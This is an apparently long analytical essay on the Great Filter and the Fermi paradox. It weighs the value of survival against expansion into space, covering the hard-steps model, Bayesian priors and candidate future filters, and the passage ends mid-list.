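# Whether a bounded future justifies expansion into space: the Great Filter, survival and who expands

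## The question and the terms it uses

The Great Filter is a name for whatever stops dead matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread visibly across space. Astronomers can explain the planets, stars and galaxies they see as the product of lifeless physical processes, and nothing they see looks like the work of a civilisation. Yet the universe contains an enormous number of places where one might have begun. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) concluded that some part of the process that leads from chemistry to a spreading civilisation must be very hard. Humanity has completed some of that process and does not know how much of the difficulty remains.

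If much of the Great Filter still lies ahead, getting past it will require sacrifices. Hanson's suggestions include protecting ecosystems even if that substantially slows economic growth, taking special care over physics experiments that might destroy the world, and building sealed habitats in which a few people could outlive a disaster. Such sacrifices are often justified by the size of the future beyond the filter, which could be billions of years of life around a vast number of stars. But the future may have limits that make it worth far less than that. Would it then still be worth getting past the filter? And is spreading worth pursuing for a civilisation that could also survive near home? Someone can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so it helps to have separate terms for survival and spreading.

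### The Great Silence and the Great Filter

The Great Silence is the absence of any observed sign of civilisations beyond Earth. The puzzle it raises is often called the Fermi paradox. According to Hanson, a civilisation would visibly change its star's light if, for example, it dropped a small amount of nuclear waste into the star or turned its asteroids into a swarm of solar collectors. In our own solar system, nobody has dismantled Jupiter. The Great Silence refers to the absence of large works like these, since a small colony hidden in the asteroid belt could easily have escaped notice.

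The Great Filter is the sum of the obstacles between dead matter and a lasting civilisation that expands visibly through space. Hanson sets out the path in nine steps, and admits that the list is incomplete:

1. the right star system
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
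8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonization explosion"

The filter is a total, so the same filter can be split differently between the steps behind us and those ahead. Suppose one planet in a million produces a technological civilisation, and one such civilisation in a million spreads. Then one planet in a trillion produces a civilisation that spreads, and half of the filter, counted in factors of ten, is behind us. If instead every planet produced a technological civilisation but only one in a trillion of those spread, the sky would look just as empty, but the whole filter would be ahead of us.

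According to Hanson's blog post *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, the observable universe holds about 2^80 stars (roughly a trillion trillion), and about 2^60 of them lie within a billion light years. A dead planet's chance of producing a visible civilisation must therefore be at most about 1 in 2^60 to 1 in 2^80.

### Surviving without passing the filter

In Hanson's definition, the path ends with expansion. A civilisation that lived in peace and comfort on one planet for a billion years, with no wish to leave, would still not have passed the filter. Hanson's 1998 essay explicitly counts "permanently banning colonization" alongside self-destruction when it estimates humanity's remaining chance of failure. It also considers the possibility that fast travel between stars is effectively impossible, in which case humanity would have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar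 system at any substantial speed.

A later post by Hanson, *Two Types of Future Filters*, develops the point with the example of a world government. It might forbid expansion for as long as life lasted, for fear that colonists around other stars would escape its control and eventually outgrow it. Hanson calls this a disaster of too much coordination, and fears it about as much as the wars and collapses that come from too little. Yet the people under that government need not be badly off.

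Human extinction would also not necessarily be a filter. Hanson estimates that the Earth can support life for about another 1.5 billion years, so a catastrophe that killed every human but spared most other life might leave time for another species to reach a similar level and then spread. He classes such a catastrophe as a delay rather than a filter.

The definition also sets no condition on how well anyone lives. Hanson expects that the travellers could be self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram. If such machines spread across the galaxy, they would pass the filter even if none of them could feel anything.

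### Existential risk and astronomical expansion

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why it would be a poor choice to define the term by extinction alone. Humanity will die out at some point whatever it does, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, so only *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. Even that need not be a loss if humanity were replaced by another species, or a kind of artificial being, that was also intelligent and sentient. And some futures in which people survive are about as bad as extinction. One of Greaves's examples is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery. A pandemic that killed a tenth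 of humanity would be horrific, but not an existential catastrophe if humanity fully recovered.

Astronomical expansion is the settlement or use of resources beyond the solar system by life or machines that originate on Earth. The boundary is partly a matter of convention. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses "astronomical trajectories" for expansion beyond a civilisation's home planet, so a city on Mars would count as the start of one. The narrower definition used here excludes a city on Mars but includes a robot mining the asteroids of another star, even if no human ever follows it. Baum and colleagues also think civilisation is unlikely to stay broadly as it is now into the distant future, so one that never leaves the solar system may still change radically.

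How fast the value of the future can grow depends heavily on whether humanity expands into space or stays on Earth. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2022) models the two cases separately, as part of a test of the view that effects on the far future should mainly decide what we do now. In the model with interstellar settlement, potential value grows with the cube of time. If settlers move outward in every direction at a constant speed, doubling the time doubles the radius of the settled region and multiplies its volume by eight. In the other model, humanity remains on Earth and reaches a steady state, where each further century adds about as much value as the one before.

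### Expected value and the total view

Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, so people usually compare them by expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a 1% chance of paying £1,000 and a 99% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of £10.

The same arithmetic applies to survival. Tarsney assumes that $1 million spent on the best public health programmes in poor countries buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. A grant of the same size that lowered the risk of human extinction by one in a billion (an invented figure) would match this if humanity's survival were worth ten trillion years of healthy life, which is what a population of ten billion would live through in a thousand years. Tarsney shows both the power of this kind of reasoning and a common worry about it. The verdict can come to depend on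 tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

Calculating expected value also requires a way to score outcomes. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare in it, with no upper limit. If ten billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 50, the total is 500 billion. If twenty billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 30, the total is 600 billion. On the total view the second outcome is better, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. Someone who accepts this view has a reason to care about room and resources, since more of both can support more lives.

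Greaves notes that the total view quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad, but that this is less clear on other views. "Person-affecting" views tie the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, and it is hard to settle what they imply about people who would never exist. Some philosophers give so much priority to reducing suffering that they may not regard extinction as bad at all.

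### The value of survival and the added value of expansion

Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This measure includes the value of expansion, so we must split it into two parts to answer the present question. The value of survival is how much better it is for civilisation to continue, even without expansion, than to end. The added value of expansion is how much better a surviving civilisation's future is if it expands than if it stays near home. If expansion makes civilisation last longer, for instance by letting people outlive the Sun, that extra lifespan counts towards the added value of expansion.

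An invented example shows how far the two can differ. In it, extinction now has a value of 0 and a long, good future near home has a value of 1,000. How much expansion adds depends on how value grows with size, and the table shows two extreme cases.

| | Value levels off | Value keeps growing with resources |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 0 |
| Survival near home | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Survival and expansion | 1,001 | 1,000,000 |
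| **Value of survival** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Added value of expansion** | 1 | 999,000 |

If value levels off, survival is worth a thousand times as much as the further step of expanding into space. A person who believed this would have far more reason to prevent extinction than to build starships.

The expected value of the future is *s* × (*S* + *e* × *A*), where *s* is the chance that civilisation survives, *e* is the chance that a surviving civilisation expands, *S* is the value of survival and *A* is the added value of expansion. In this example, *s* is 80%, *e* is 50% and *S* is 1,000 units. A safety programme raises *s* to 90%, while a launch programme leaves *s* unchanged and raises *e* to 60%. If value levels off, the safety programme adds about 100 units and the launch programme adds 0.08. If value keeps growing, the launch programme adds more, about 80,000 units compared with about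 50,000 for the safety programme.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, draws a similar distinction between what an action achieves by changing the probability of existential catastrophe and what it achieves by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. The distinction is slightly different because expansion is only one of many ways in which a surviving civilisation could do better or worse. Fairer institutions or wiser values, for example, would improve a future without catastrophe even if nobody ever left the solar system.

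How much value expansion adds also affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's main definitions require the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, and Greaves regards both 90% and 50% as reasonable thresholds. If value levels off as in the table, the contented civilisation that stays on one planet for a billion years gives up about 0.1% of what an expanding civilisation would have achieved, far below either threshold. If value keeps growing, it gives up 99.9%, and a permanent decision to stay at home would qualify as an existential catastrophe even though nobody suffers from it. People could therefore agree on all the facts about that civilisation and still disagree about whether it had undergone an existential catastrophe.

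Both quantities can also be negative. Greaves mentions writers who think humanity harms other species so much that its early extinction would be a net gain, and anyone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness could likewise think expansion would be a net loss.

### Four limits on the future

A bounded future is one whose total value has a limit. The limit could come from any of four sources, each of which may reduce the value of survival and the added value of expansion by different amounts.

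- The resources within reach are finite, because the speed of light and the expansion of space confine any civilisation that leaves Earth to a limited region, the reachable universe.
- Extinction risk may continue in every later century, so that a civilisation which escapes one danger can still expect another to end it before long.
- Value may level off as civilisation grows, in which case a happy and peaceful society of a hundred billion people, which MacAskill and Assadi call "Common-sense utopia", might already be close to the best that any future could achieve.
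- Other civilisations may arise within the reachable universe or arrive from beyond it, and they would use some of the resources that humanity left alone.

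## What the absence of visible civilisations implies about human survival

Hanson argues that the Great Silence, the absence of visible civilisations elsewhere, may be a warning about our own future. He reasons that life expands into whatever territory it can use, and that a civilisation expanding between the stars would change them in ways astronomers could see. Astronomers see no such changes, so this kind of expansion must almost never begin. Whatever prevents it elsewhere may also prevent it here.

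### Why Hanson expects colonisation, and expects to see it

Life on Earth has spread to almost every place that can support it. Only a few individuals need to try an empty habitat, because if they succeed, their descendants fill it. Hanson's example from human history is imperial China, which closed itself to exploration while competing peoples in Europe carried on. He expects technological civilisations to spread in the same way, even one whose members mostly live in virtual reality. They would still want more matter and energy to run better computers, and would have reason to live in several places so that no local disaster could kill them all. The prediction depends on competition, and would fail for a society that could stop every dissenting group from leaving.

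Distance is not much of an obstacle, given enough time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, considers robotic probes that would land on a planet or asteroid, build copies of themselves from local material and send those onwards. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth of light speed they might take twenty million. Only one civilisation would need to send them, and some planets are billions of years older than the Earth. A civilisation on one of those planets could have collapsed a thousand times, or stayed at home for fifty thousand years, and still have arrived here long ago.

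Hanson doubts that the colonists arrived and set our region aside as a nature reserve. Keeping a reserve means giving up its resources and guarding it against poachers, which is a handicap in competition with groups that use everything they can reach. The reserve would also have to be enormous, because our galaxy looks much like its neighbours. He concludes that, leaving aside roughly the last million years, no civilisation has begun a lasting expansion anywhere in the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us.

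The nine steps from a suitable star system to a colonisation explosion therefore cannot all be as easy as they look. Yet biologists have plausible accounts of how self-copying molecules, complex cells and big brains arose, and technological optimists have plausible accounts of how a species like ours could reach the stars. Hanson concludes that "someone's story is wrong". If there are other routes to a spreading civilisation, perhaps starting from a quite different chemistry, the absence of visible civilisations is even more puzzling, because our own route would have to be harder still.

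Some astronomers have put the mistake in the last step. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, thought that a civilisation would either destroy itself with nuclear weapons or lose the aggressive habits that lead to galactic empires. Hanson objects that this explanation works only if almost every civilisation, whatever its biology and history, fails to expand. If 99% stayed at home for such reasons, that would account for only two of the roughly 22 factors of ten in the filter. Hanson expects most of the filter to lie in the evolution of life and intelligence, which he thinks we understand least.

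Others object that there is no puzzle, because the search has barely begun. For radio signals they have a good case. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) calculate the chance that Earth would have received a signal during the roughly 65 years we have been able to listen. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance is below 42%. It falls below 6% if planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation that sends signals, as Earth did. The lack of signals so far is therefore unsurprising. But Hanson's argument concerns colonists, and Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) reply in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* that a colonisation explosion would have been obvious by now, however few frequencies anyone has searched.

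### The formula

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, put the argument into a formula. *N* is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, *p* is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our present stage, and *q* is the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to become visible across the universe. The expected number of visible civilisations is then

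*N* × *p* × *q*.

Astronomers see no other civilisations, so *Npq* should be of order 1 at most. The chance of seeing none would be about 37% if *Npq* were exactly 1, but only about 0.005% if it were 10.

Verendel and Häggström take *N* to be around 10^22. If *p* is 10^-21, about ten planets in the observable universe would reach our stage, and *q* could be as high as about 0.1. If *p* is 10^-2, so that one planet in a hundred reaches our stage, there would have been about 10^20 civilisations like ours, and *q* could be no higher than about 10^-20. The more easily planets produce civilisations, the more pessimistic we have to be about what happens to those civilisations next.

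A civilisation can survive without ever expanding, though, so a low *q* is evidence of extinction risk only to the extent that extinction is what stops civilisations from spreading.

### Whether life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit," he wrote. If a rover found bacteria there that had evolved independently of life on Earth, life would have started twice around one star. It must then have started millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin could not be the hard step. The filter would have to come later, and more of it might lie ahead of us. Fossils of something like a trilobite would be worse, because they would rule out more of the early steps, and a vertebrate skeleton would be worse still.

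It matters whether the Martian life arose independently of life on Earth, because meteorites can carry material between planets. Hanson points out that if life began on one of the two planets and spread to the other, we would learn little about how hard it is for life to start.

Verendel and Häggström tested Bostrom's reasoning with Bayesian statistics, in which one begins with a spread of probabilities over the unknown quantities (a prior) and revises it as evidence comes in. They split *p* into two parts. The first, *r*, is the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life, about as advanced as an amoeba. The second, *s*, is the chance that such life goes on to produce a civilisation like ours. They then asked how the expected value of *q* changes when one first takes account of the silence, and then supposes that somebody finds life on one other planet. They tried three priors:

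- In the first, *r*, *s* and *q* are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
- In the second, they are still independent, but each order of magnitude between 10^-100 and 1 is equally likely. This is a log-uniform prior. Verendel and Häggström find it more reasonable, because the first prior gives a probability of just 10^-50 to the idea that *r* is below 10^-50, and life might well depend on a chemical accident as rare as that.
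- In the third, *r*, *s* and *q* are all equal to one another, and their shared value follows the log-uniform prior. The thought behind it is that a universe may be generally friendly to complexity or generally hostile to it.

Their graphs show the direction of change for varying numbers of planets. With *N* set to 10^22, the same three priors give these expected values of *q*:

| Prior | Silence alone | Silence, and simple life on one planet | Silence, and a human-level civilisation on one planet |
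|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 4% | 2% | about 10^-19 |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.42% | 0.35% | about 10^-21 |
| All equal, log-uniform | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-8 | 3 × 10^-8 |

Under both independent priors, Bostrom is right that the discovery would be bad news. We see no other civilisations, so the product of *r*, *s* and *q* must be tiny. Finding simple life makes it less likely that *r* is the reason, and more likely that *s* or *q* is. But the size of the effect varies enormously. Under the log-uniform prior, microbes on Mars would lower the expected value of *q* by only about a sixth, because the steps from microbes to civilisation could still account for nearly all of the difficulty. Finding a second civilisation at our own level would lower the expected value drastically, because the difficulty would then have to lie beyond that level.

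Under the third prior, finding simple alien life is good news, because it suggests a universe in which all the steps are easier, including the later ones. The expected value of *q* rises about a hundredfold. It remains minute, however, because three equal chances must multiply to about 10^-22 or less.

Verendel and Häggström consider the third prior too extreme to be a very good choice. They also show that its result holds when a small amount of the first prior is mixed in so that no combination of values is ruled out. With so little data, the prior largely determines the answer, and they call all such conclusions highly tentative. Their calculation doesn't count our own existence as evidence. Like Bostrom, they hold that every observer must come from a planet where observers evolved, however rare such planets are. They accept that our existence would count differently under a rival rule,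 the self-indication assumption.

### The hard-steps model

If the expected value of *q* depends so heavily on how difficult the past was, it would help to find evidence of that difficulty in the Earth's history. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed a way to do this in 1983. Humans appeared when the Earth was roughly 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Carter compared this with the time that intelligent life would take to evolve on a typical planet. If that time were much shorter than the life of a star, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. The two times are unlikely to be about the same, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear fusion. He concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On most planets it therefore never evolves, and on the few where it does, it must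 do so within the star's lifetime.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) roughly estimates how odd the coincidence would be, using about 3,000 types of radioactive nuclei, whose half-lives are unrelated to the Earth's orbit. Only 38 of them, or 1.3%, have a half-life within a factor of ten of one year.

Hanson explains the consequences with a lock-picking example. You have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The first has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on up to five. You would need great luck to open them all in time, but the rare successes have a pattern.

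| Lock | Usual time needed (hours) | Average time in the successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |

In the successful attempts, the fourth and fifth locks take equally long on average, even though the fifth is ten times as hard. An average of 0.24 hours remains at the end.

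This happens because a hard lock has a small and almost constant chance of opening in any given minute. If a step succeeds at a rate *f*, the chance of completing it within a short time *t* is about *f* × *t*, so a success is as likely to come early as late. A lower *f* makes success rarer without changing when it comes. When all *n* hard steps are completed within a window of length *W*, each step takes *W*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the average time left over is the same.

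Hanson applied the model to the fossil record, found a typical gap of about 0.3 billion years between major innovations, and estimated seven to nine hard biological steps. He then took nine such steps and added two that a planet gets only one chance at: starting with the right planet and star, and avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation. If each of the eleven steps had about a 1% chance of success, the chance of passing them all would be 10^-22, low enough to explain why we see no other civilisations. In this illustration, humanity has passed ten of the steps and has about a 1% chance of passing the last.

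Hanson's step count also implied that the Earth would remain habitable for only about 0.3 billion more years. More recent models put the end of complex life on land, or of the whole biosphere, between 1 and 1.9 billion years away. If 1 billion years remain out of a window of 5.6 billion, the formula gives four or five hard steps. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) reports that most published counts converge on a similar range, four to six.

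However, we can infer almost nothing about the size of the filter from the timing. A step that typically takes 30 billion years and one that typically takes 30 trillion leave the same trace on the rare planets where both succeed. So even someone who fully accepts the model cannot tell from the fossils whether the past steps were hard enough to explain why we see no other civilisations.

### Whether there were any hard steps

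Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that the model is needed. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and are fairly even, as the model predicts. Mills and colleagues accept both observations but argue that they have other explanations.

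An event may look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. The ancestors of algae and land plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had done something very similar with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. This amoeba and two relatives are the only known species in their photosynthetic group, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If all three had lived and died out in the Precambrian, over half a billion years ago, nobody would know that they had existed.

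The success of an innovation can also prevent it from happening again. The first organisms to make it may fill the available niche so thoroughly that later ones never get started. Some also destroy the conditions that made their own origin possible. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, which living things later added.

The even spacing has a geological explanation. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, and the air held almost none for roughly the first 52% of the Earth's history. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of the present level, judging by the highest permanent settlements. The air did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the Earth's history to date. Carter found it hard to think of any reason why intelligent life should have been greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues attribute the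 delay to conditions on Earth. Humans evolved fairly soon, in geological terms, after they could have survived here.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their alternative works only if oxygen was likely to build up. This may have been likely once the right kind of photosynthesis existed, but they say that nobody knows how typical the Earth's starting conditions were. A planet with a different mass or chemistry might never accumulate enough oxygen, which would be a filter that we have already passed. If their alternative is right and suitable planets are common, *p* in the formula would be high, and almost every civilisation at our stage would have to fail to expand.

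The origin of life is the step with the most new evidence. Life seems to have appeared soon after the Earth became habitable, which suggests that it starts easily. But if intelligence usually takes about 4 billion years to evolve from the first cells, only planets where life started early would produce observers, even if early starts were rare. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for this when comparing a fast origin with a slow one. Using the oldest microfossils, from 3.7 billion years ago, he finds odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a fast origin. The odds rise to 13 to 1 if he instead uses a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all present life lived 4.2 billion years ago.

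The strength of this evidence is still disputed. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to whether the calculation should count the time up to the present or the whole period in which life could have begun. Kipping's odds also apply only to planets with conditions like those of the early Earth, which may be rare. Odds of 13 to 1 make the origin of life a weaker candidate for the filter, but they are not evidence about how likely any of the later steps are.

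### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the empty sky should never have been a surprise, whereas the arguments above treat it as one that needs an explanation. They criticise how people use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life and how long a civilisation remains detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, and so treat the guesses as certain.

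A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation arising around a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the best guess for each, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars one would then expect 100 civilisations, and the probability of finding none would be 3.7 × 10^-44, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

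Drawing each factor at random from its range instead, multiplying the nine together, and repeating this many times gives an empty galaxy in 21.45% of cases. A few small factors are enough to make the product tiny, and drawing a few small ones is not particularly unlikely. The average number of civilisations is still 100 because a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real Drake equation. They first mixed and matched the values that earlier authors had published for each factor, which gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Their second method used their own assessment of the science. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, since nobody knows which reaction started it, how much suitable material it needed or how often it happens. They therefore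 gave its rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, yet the chance that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

These figures do not account for what astronomers have observed. The lack of radio signals from nearby stars raises them by only a few percentage points. The absence of colonists raises them much more, if we assume that colonists would have settled our part of the galaxy by now. The chance that we are alone then rises to 99.6% for the galaxy and 85% for the observable universe.

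What the silence implies for human survival depends on which factors it leads us to revise. Evidence that a product is small mostly lowers our estimates of its most uncertain factors. Depending on the observation used, the median fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of 2 at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. Under Verendel and Häggström's independent log-uniform prior, the silence likewise lowers the expected value of *q* only slightly, from 0.43% to 0.42%.

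This conclusion depends on the ranges assumed. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but they assumed that between 1% and 100% of intelligent species become detectable, and that detectable civilisations last between 100 years and 10 billion years. With those ranges, the silence was bound to lower mainly the estimate of how often life begins. They acknowledge that the conclusion could change if the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past to less than about seven orders of magnitude. The work of Kipping and of Mills and colleagues matters to the second condition, because the more confident biologists become that the past steps were easy, the more the silence should worry us.

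It is reasonable, on the whole, to be much less uncertain about the future than about the origin of life. A danger that destroyed 99.99% of civilisations would reduce their number by four factors of ten. To reduce it by twenty, the danger would have to destroy all but one in 10^20, including nearly all the cautious and lucky ones. Bostrom thinks the most plausible candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster. Nobody can rule this out, but it requires a much more specific assumption than uncertainty about the chemistry of life's origin does.

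The same reasoning limits how much comfort we can take. Survival odds of 90% and 1% differ by about two factors of ten, while the other uncertainties span hundreds of factors of ten, so an empty sky gives us little evidence about which odds are right. Dissolving the paradox removes only one reason to expect disaster. Finding out how dangerous nuclear weapons or engineered viruses are still requires studying them directly.

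### What new observations could change

Telescopes may soon add evidence about the earlier steps. Haqq-Misra and colleagues imagine a large space telescope that examines the atmospheres of about 60 suitable planets for signs of life. If it found none, astronomers could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of such planets have detectable life. That would barely constrain the filter, since 5% is still a huge number of planets. Finding life would teach us far more. If all 60 planets had life and a second telescope found no technology on any of them, then at most about 5% of planets with life would have detectable technology. The main obstacles would then probably lie somewhere between simple life and a lasting technological civilisation, a stretch that humanity has only partly completed.

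Hanson and Haqq-Misra and colleagues seem to disagree about whether finding other civilisations would be good news for humanity. Hanson thinks radio signals from another civilisation would be bad news, and worse the closer their source, because they would show that life easily reaches our stage and then fails to spread. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think finding many planets with large-scale, sustainable technology would be a cause for celebration, because it would show that others had survived the period we are now in.

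Both can be right, because survival and expansion are different things. A galaxy with many ancient civilisations, each still living around its own star, would be strong evidence that a species like ours can survive, but also that such species seldom or never expand. Discovering one should delight someone who thinks that most of the value of the future lies in survival near home, and dismay someone who thinks that nearly all of it lies among the stars.

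## What follows if the filter lies ahead of us

If most of the Great Filter lies ahead, between our present stage and the settlement of other stars, then something stops nearly every civilisation like ours. Many of the dangers people fear most, including some that could well kill us, are poor candidates for the filter.

### What a danger must be like to be the filter

To do most of the filtering, a danger must meet three conditions:

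- Nearly every civilisation runs into it before spreading.
- Almost no civilisation gets past it.
- It leaves nothing that astronomers could see from far away.

The hardest of these requirements to meet is that the filter must stop almost every civilisation. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines a million alien civilisations that differ from one another more than kangaroos differ from squid. If just one of them had spread across a billion light years, we would have noticed.

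Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose a civilisation needs 1,000 years to get from its first nuclear weapons to a lasting colony around another star, and only one in 10^20 survives that long. The danger would have to destroy about 4.5% of the remaining civilisations every year for 1,000 years. The risk would also have to be much the same for all of them. If one civilisation in a million were calmer and faced a risk of only 0.1% a year, about 37% of the calmer ones would survive. That is roughly four in ten million of all civilisations, tens of trillions of times more than the assumed one in 10^20.

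A grave danger can still fall far short of this. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If every civilisation faced those odds once, five in six would survive, and the danger would account for less than a tenth of one factor of ten. The conditions are easier to meet if most of the filter is behind us. If only two factors of ten remained, a danger that stopped 99% of civilisations would be enough to account for them.

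### Natural disasters, war and disease

Natural disasters are too rare to be the filter ahead of us. Wilman and colleagues report that asteroids about 10 kilometres across, like the one blamed for the end of the dinosaurs, strike the Earth roughly every 100 million years. Asteroids 1 kilometre across arrive about every 100,000 years, and one might kill a quarter of humanity as food supplies collapsed. Gamma-ray bursts, narrow jets of intense radiation from dying stars, can be lethal across thousands of light years and could set life back on many planets at once. But Wilman and colleagues estimate that the Earth suffers only about one catastrophic burst or nearby supernova per billion years. Hanson thinks a million years is plenty of time for humanity to start expanding, if it ever will, and the chance of a catastrophic burst or supernova in that time is about 0.1%.

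Records of past disasters can make a planet look safer than it is, because nobody is left to study the planets where everyone died. *Could AI be the Great Filter* (Bailey, 2023) gives a formula for this effect. If half of all inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe, and observers survive on one in ten of those, then only 9% of the planets that still have observers will have a catastrophe in their past. The estimates for supernovae and bursts mostly avoid the problem, since astronomers base them on how stars form across the galaxy rather than on Earth's rocks.

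Nuclear war is a better candidate in some ways. Any species that learns enough physics could build the weapons, and astronomers around other stars would probably never notice the war. But it is hard to believe that nuclear war would destroy almost every civilisation. *Don't fear the Filter* (Alexander, 2014) rejects both nuclear war and global warming because a few civilisations would surely avoid them. Bailey adds that nuclear weapons require scarce expertise, and that the countries that have them have so far been afraid to use them. Even if a war ended humanity, the Earth might produce another civilisation. Hanson judges in a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, that a full-scale nuclear war today would not prevent this. War would be a filter only if the later civilisations kept destroying themselves too.

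Engineered pathogens have the same weakness. A civilisation that learned to rewrite living cells could make a disease that killed its own members, and its planet would look unchanged from a distance. But the disease might not reach everyone, and a few survivors on a remote island, or in the sealed habitats that Hanson recommends, could be enough to start again. A pathogen designed for one species would probably spare most others. Some civilisations might hardly be vulnerable at all, because their members live far apart or run on silicon. Humanity has good reason to fear such a disease, but engineered diseases would have to destroy almost every civilisation to explain the empty sky.

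### Dying out through low birth rates

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that civilisations disappear because their members have too few children. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan extends the trend and expects the average to settle at about 1.35. Each generation would then be about 64% as large as the one before, so the population would shrink tenfold about every 150 years. In this projection, the world population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to 1 billion by 2300 and reaches 10,000 around 3000. If the average settled at 0.6 instead, the population would fall to 10,000 by 2434.

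Dougan expects the same elsewhere. A species that builds a civilisation must first reach the top of its food chain, where animals tend to have few offspring. It then learns to keep its infants alive and control its reproduction, and as life becomes more comfortable it finds things to do other than raise children. These steps could be common, and a slow decline would leave nothing for astronomers to see.

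Dougan's theory holds only if fertility stays low in every subgroup of almost every species for centuries. Suppose a community of ten million people, about 0.1% of humanity, has three children per woman, and its descendants do the same. It grows by 43% per generation and passes ten billion in about 560 years, long before the population falls to 10,000 in Dougan's main projection. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has ever reversed a fall in fertility. That pattern is real, but it covers only some decades in the history of one species. Natural selection also favours whichever groups have more children.

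Machines could carry on even if their makers dwindled, but Dougan thinks they will never become conscious and will stop working once nobody is left to use them. Dougan again cites the empty sky as evidence, arguing that conscious machines would have colonised the galaxy. This assumes that many civilisations have reached the point of building advanced machines, but we don't know whether they have. A machine also doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself and travel.

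### Filters without extinction

In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson distinguishes steps that life can attempt repeatedly from those that are settled permanently. He uses this distinction to explain why most disasters would only delay expansion, since complex cells and sexual reproduction would probably survive and evolution could rebuild the rest. A decision never to expand would be harder to undo.

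Hanson used to worry about equally about too much coordination and too little. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he concludes that a stable world government which forbids expansion is the biggest part of the filter still ahead. Cultures around the world are merging, and governments are becoming larger and more capable. Hanson expects these trends to resume even after a collapse, and to end in a government that can suppress any dissent that might bring it down. He sees four possible outcomes in the long run:

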